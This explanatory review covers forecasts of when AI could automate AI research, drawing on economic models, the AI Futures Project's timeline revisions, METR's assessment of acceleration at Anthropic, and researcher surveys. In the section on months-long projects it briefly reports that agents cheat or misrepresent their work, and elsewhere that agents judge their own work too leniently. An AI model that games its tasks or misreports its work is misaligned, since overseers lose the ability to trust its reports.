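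*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. When a laboratory first uses a new agent, it can quickly make improvements that people had left undone because they weren't worth the effort. Progress then slows until a better agent can make improvements that the first one couldn't. A speed-up measured in the first few months may therefore be larger than the lasting one.

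### Physical experiments

Outside AI research, the slowest steps often happen away from a computer. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* considers a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Making these steps 100 times as fast would shorten the project by less than 5%. Peer review can add years of revisions, and finding willing reviewers now takes months.

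Robots can extend automation to laboratory work, but they can't speed up every step. In an invented example, a ten-week biology project has one week of data analysis, two weeks of work at the bench and seven weeks of waiting for cells to grow. Agents that do the analysis 100 times as fast shorten the project to about nine weeks. If robots also do the bench work ten times as fast, the project takes 7.2 weeks, including the same seven weeks of waiting, which makes it 1.4 times as fast as the original.

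A robotic laboratory can grow many sets of cells at once. This produces more results per year, and it may shorten projects if researchers can test 50 variants together instead of one after another. It helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

### Where results improve the agents themselves

Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the effect of AI on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. These three factors are enough to estimate how much a given agent speeds up cancer research. In AI research, the results also change these factors, because a better training method can produce a better agent for the next project.

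Chan and colleagues emphasise how quickly this can happen. A company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, and agents can quickly test many changes to AI software. Research on computer chips also leads to better AI, but only after years of manufacturing and construction. Most biology research lacks this feedback loop. A discovery about how worms age may be important, but it doesn't make the agent that helped find it any better at biology.

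Faster AI research can still benefit other sciences if it produces agents that are useful to them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this may not happen automatically, because agents could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at tasks that are harder to check. Chan and colleagues note that agents in fields such as biology may have to learn from slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. Experiments that require growing cells would still take time, even with much better agents.

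## Forecasts of automated research

Economic models describe the conditions under which AI research could start to speed itself up, but not when this might happen. Forecasters' dates range from early 2027 to well into the next century, in large part because they are predicting different events.

### Coders, researchers and general AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, defines two of its three main milestones by what an AI company would be willing to give up:

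- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first two compare AI alone with people alone. A company could pass either milestone and still get more done with both.

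In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in November 2026 that all of the project's forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

OpenAI's automated researcher is more loosely defined. The Indian Express describes it as a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028, which leaves open how much people would still contribute. The date is a company target and doesn't indicate how likely OpenAI is to meet it. OpenAI says it reached an earlier step, the research intern, in September.

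Chan and colleagues make a narrower prediction about the length of projects that AI can complete. Their paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so it isn't the view of a single company or camp.

The latest dates come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports the survey's results. Language models largely drafted the review, and people checked it.

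| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | – |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
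| Chan and colleagues | AI completes research projects that take months | Mid-2028 | Recent growth in METR's time horizon continues |
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) | – |
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) | – |

The forecasts in the last two rows are 69 years apart, even though machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. Part of the gap may be the time companies would need to adopt them, but Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey is three years old and doesn't specifically cover AI research, which could be automated long before other work.

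Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang do not. If the companies slow down and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that won't show whether the forecast was right.

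### Months-long projects by mid-2028

Chan and colleagues made their prediction by extrapolating METR's recent doubling time of about three months. They call such extrapolations tentative and do not give a success rate, which is an important omission.

The next table extrapolates to July 2028 using each of METR's three doubling times. The 50% column starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours, and the 80% column starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 70 minutes. The results are given as periods of full-time human work.

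| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.6 years | 6.5 months |
| 131 days | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 196 days | 7 weeks | 3 days |

If progress follows the fastest trend, the forecast is cautious at a 50% success rate, because agents would be finishing projects that take a person several years. The forecast also holds for the middle trend at 50% success, or the fastest at 80%. If a laboratory needs 80% reliability and progress follows the middle trend, its agents could only do projects that take a person three weeks.

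These forecasts assume that the trend for self-contained software tasks also applies to research. Chan and colleagues list reasons to doubt this, including that agents cheat or misrepresent their work. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

### Ten times the pace after full automation

Chan and colleagues also estimate how much AI progress could accelerate once AI does all of the research. They use the same equation for technological progress as Tadepalli, but assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to the quality of the software, *A*. The growth rate is then

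$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra researchers help and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if their ratio *r* is above 1.

Averaging earlier estimates for three areas of AI gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

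The estimate of *r* is very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The historical data also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from that growth.

The value of *λ*, 1.40, is also a problem because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, even though the paper lists duplicated work as one of the constraints on research. Halving both *λ* and *β* would leave *r* unchanged, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17.

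These months also begin at full automation. The paper gives no date for that, saying only that full automation within the next few years "should be taken seriously".

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasoning in enough detail to show what its forecast dates depend on. The table gives the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. The first two rows are for the Automated Coder and the last two are for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

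| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to new time-horizon results. Both forecasters lowered their median estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

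Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, this change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months. Nobody has measured how long the horizon must be before a company could do without its engineers, although METR can measure how fast it grows.

For that reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the time left is

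$$D \times \log_2\frac{U_{\text{AC}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}$$

where *D* is the doubling time, *U*<sub>now</sub> the current uplift and *U*<sub>AC</sub> the uplift at which an Automated Coder would exist. Kokotajlo's estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and an Automated Coder in May 2028.

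The forecast date depends heavily on the current uplift. An uplift of 4, which Anthropic's staff estimated in spring, would move the date to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study of developers, would move it to spring 2030. METR thought the study understated the benefit because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure is the median answer from 30 heavy users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. The forecasters adjusted for the unusually large jump at Mythos Preview and for their colleagues' more cautious impressions.

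Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same three people chose the inputs for all the methods. They tried to choose them before seeing the results, though Lifland had already seen those of the simple uplift model. They acknowledge they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

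### What METR's report changed in November

The latest change was mainly due to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their August model, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, the chance of such a large speedup by November was less than 4%.

They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

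| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growing benefit of AI per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Only one of the two dates in that row comes from a calculation that allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

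These five methods all rely on records from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of them, so they aren't independent evidence. If METR overestimated the acceleration, most of the forecast dates would move later. METR considered a total acceleration as low as a factor of 1.3 plausible. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.2. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If the low end of METR's range is correct, the forecasters who now think they were too cautious were about right.

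The bell curve used earlier for Anthropic's index provides a rough check on the automation-level method. On that curve, the average level rose from about 2.8 in February to 3.7 in August. If that pace continued, 90% of the research would be at the highest level, with no human in the loop, by about October 2027, which agrees with the project's date of late 2027.

But the calculation treats all steps between levels as equally hard. Moving from close direction to occasional supervision may be much easier than removing the supervisor, especially while agents still judge their own work too leniently. In August, Anthropic rated none of its work at the highest level, so there is no data yet on how long the last step takes.

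The February date depends on an even stronger assumption. In the typical simulation that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The shadow evaluations and Anthropic's test on moments when the researcher's next step was good both suggest much weaker judgment, although they used older models than those Anthropic had internally in September.

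Brendan Halstead, who writes the forecasts with Lifland and Kokotajlo, cites some contrary evidence. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Both findings could be true, since an agent may be good at predicting which change will raise a score and still be poor at deciding what to study.

The simulations also give later dates if they must match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

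### How others read the same evidence

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. He helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. His prediction is about the pace of improvement, so it could come true while companies still need human researchers.

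thezvi shares much of this concern but thinks some people are overreacting. He points out that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the predicted date a long way. He also argues that many forecasters should have changed their views months earlier, because the companies had already been describing the same acceleration.

Sceptics mainly complain that evidence is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a critic of intelligence-explosion scenarios who wrote that the report "is missing too much". The article also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is far more worried than the critic, asking for much more and better evidence. Outsiders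 must therefore decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

Most of the people who changed their forecast dates in November also belong to a small community that reads the same reports and shares many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

### Company researchers and academics

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The rest came from other technology companies, a startup and nonprofits.

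People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through step-by-step improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. People at the companies may know more, because they see new models early and watch them improve. But the companies attract believers and depend on investors, while academics described a culture that rewards criticism and where talk of an intelligence explosion can be embarrassing.

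The sample can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Many also came through personal contacts or recommendations from earlier participants. The interviews are more useful for learning why people held their views.

Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that producing ideas would be easy and that the main difficulty was recognising the good ones. The shadow evaluations support this view, because the agents started with reasonable ideas but chose poorly among them.

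Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data came up in five. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. Companies can partly replace that text with practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, which works well for code and mathematics. It is much less clear that such practice will teach agents to choose good research questions, because no quick test shows whether a choice was right.

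Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The conclusion covers only the period up to late 2027, so it provides little evidence about OpenAI's target or the mid-2028 forecast.

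Some participants named results that would change their minds. One suggested a 40-hour time horizon, which he thought was perhaps five doublings away. By April 2026 the horizon had reached at least 16 hours, leaving at most 1.3 doublings to go. Another wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive. A year later, Anthropic's staff reported a factor of 12, but only in informal polls. Such measurements are therefore unlikely to end the disagreement unless people first agree on who will make them and how.

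### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Researchers can check predictions about the intermediate steps toward automated research, and how often forecasters have had to change their dates, but nobody can yet check a forecast against the event itself. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts of any kind, so a forecaster's past accuracy is hard to judge.

The most detailed example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from April 2025. Its title refers to the year the authors considered most likely for general AI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

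In August 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario with events since then and found that they were moving at about 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. The scenario's section on coding automation in early 2026 and its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind both held up well. But China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey showed no rise in how much the public cared about AI.

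Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded that the world was five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier finding averages many indicators, while this one considers only how much AI is speeding up AI research. That measure matters most for what comes next, but it depends on an uncertain estimate from METR.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had. A major reason was that the group now expected less acceleration before that point. METR's report contradicts this expectation, and the group has since reversed much of the change to its forecast.

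The November revision was also large for such a short time. A reader's comment below the AI Futures Project's August post notes that Kokotajlo had just lowered his probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. By November, the group's estimates for nearly the same event ranged from 35% to 65%. Surprising evidence in a single report can justify a big change, but a forecast that moves this much in three months could move as far again after the next report.

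Surveys of researchers have shifted toward earlier dates, as the project's 2026 forecasts did. The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This suggests that many researchers had underestimated the pace of progress, but it doesn't show that the new date is accurate. They may have corrected too little, or overreacted to the chatbots released between the two surveys.

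Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, but calls it unlikely to come true and says it should have included intermediate steps. Such steps would have let people check by now whether the prediction was on track. In METR's investigation, which ended in late October, Anthropic's staff still described AI mainly as an assistant in their research.
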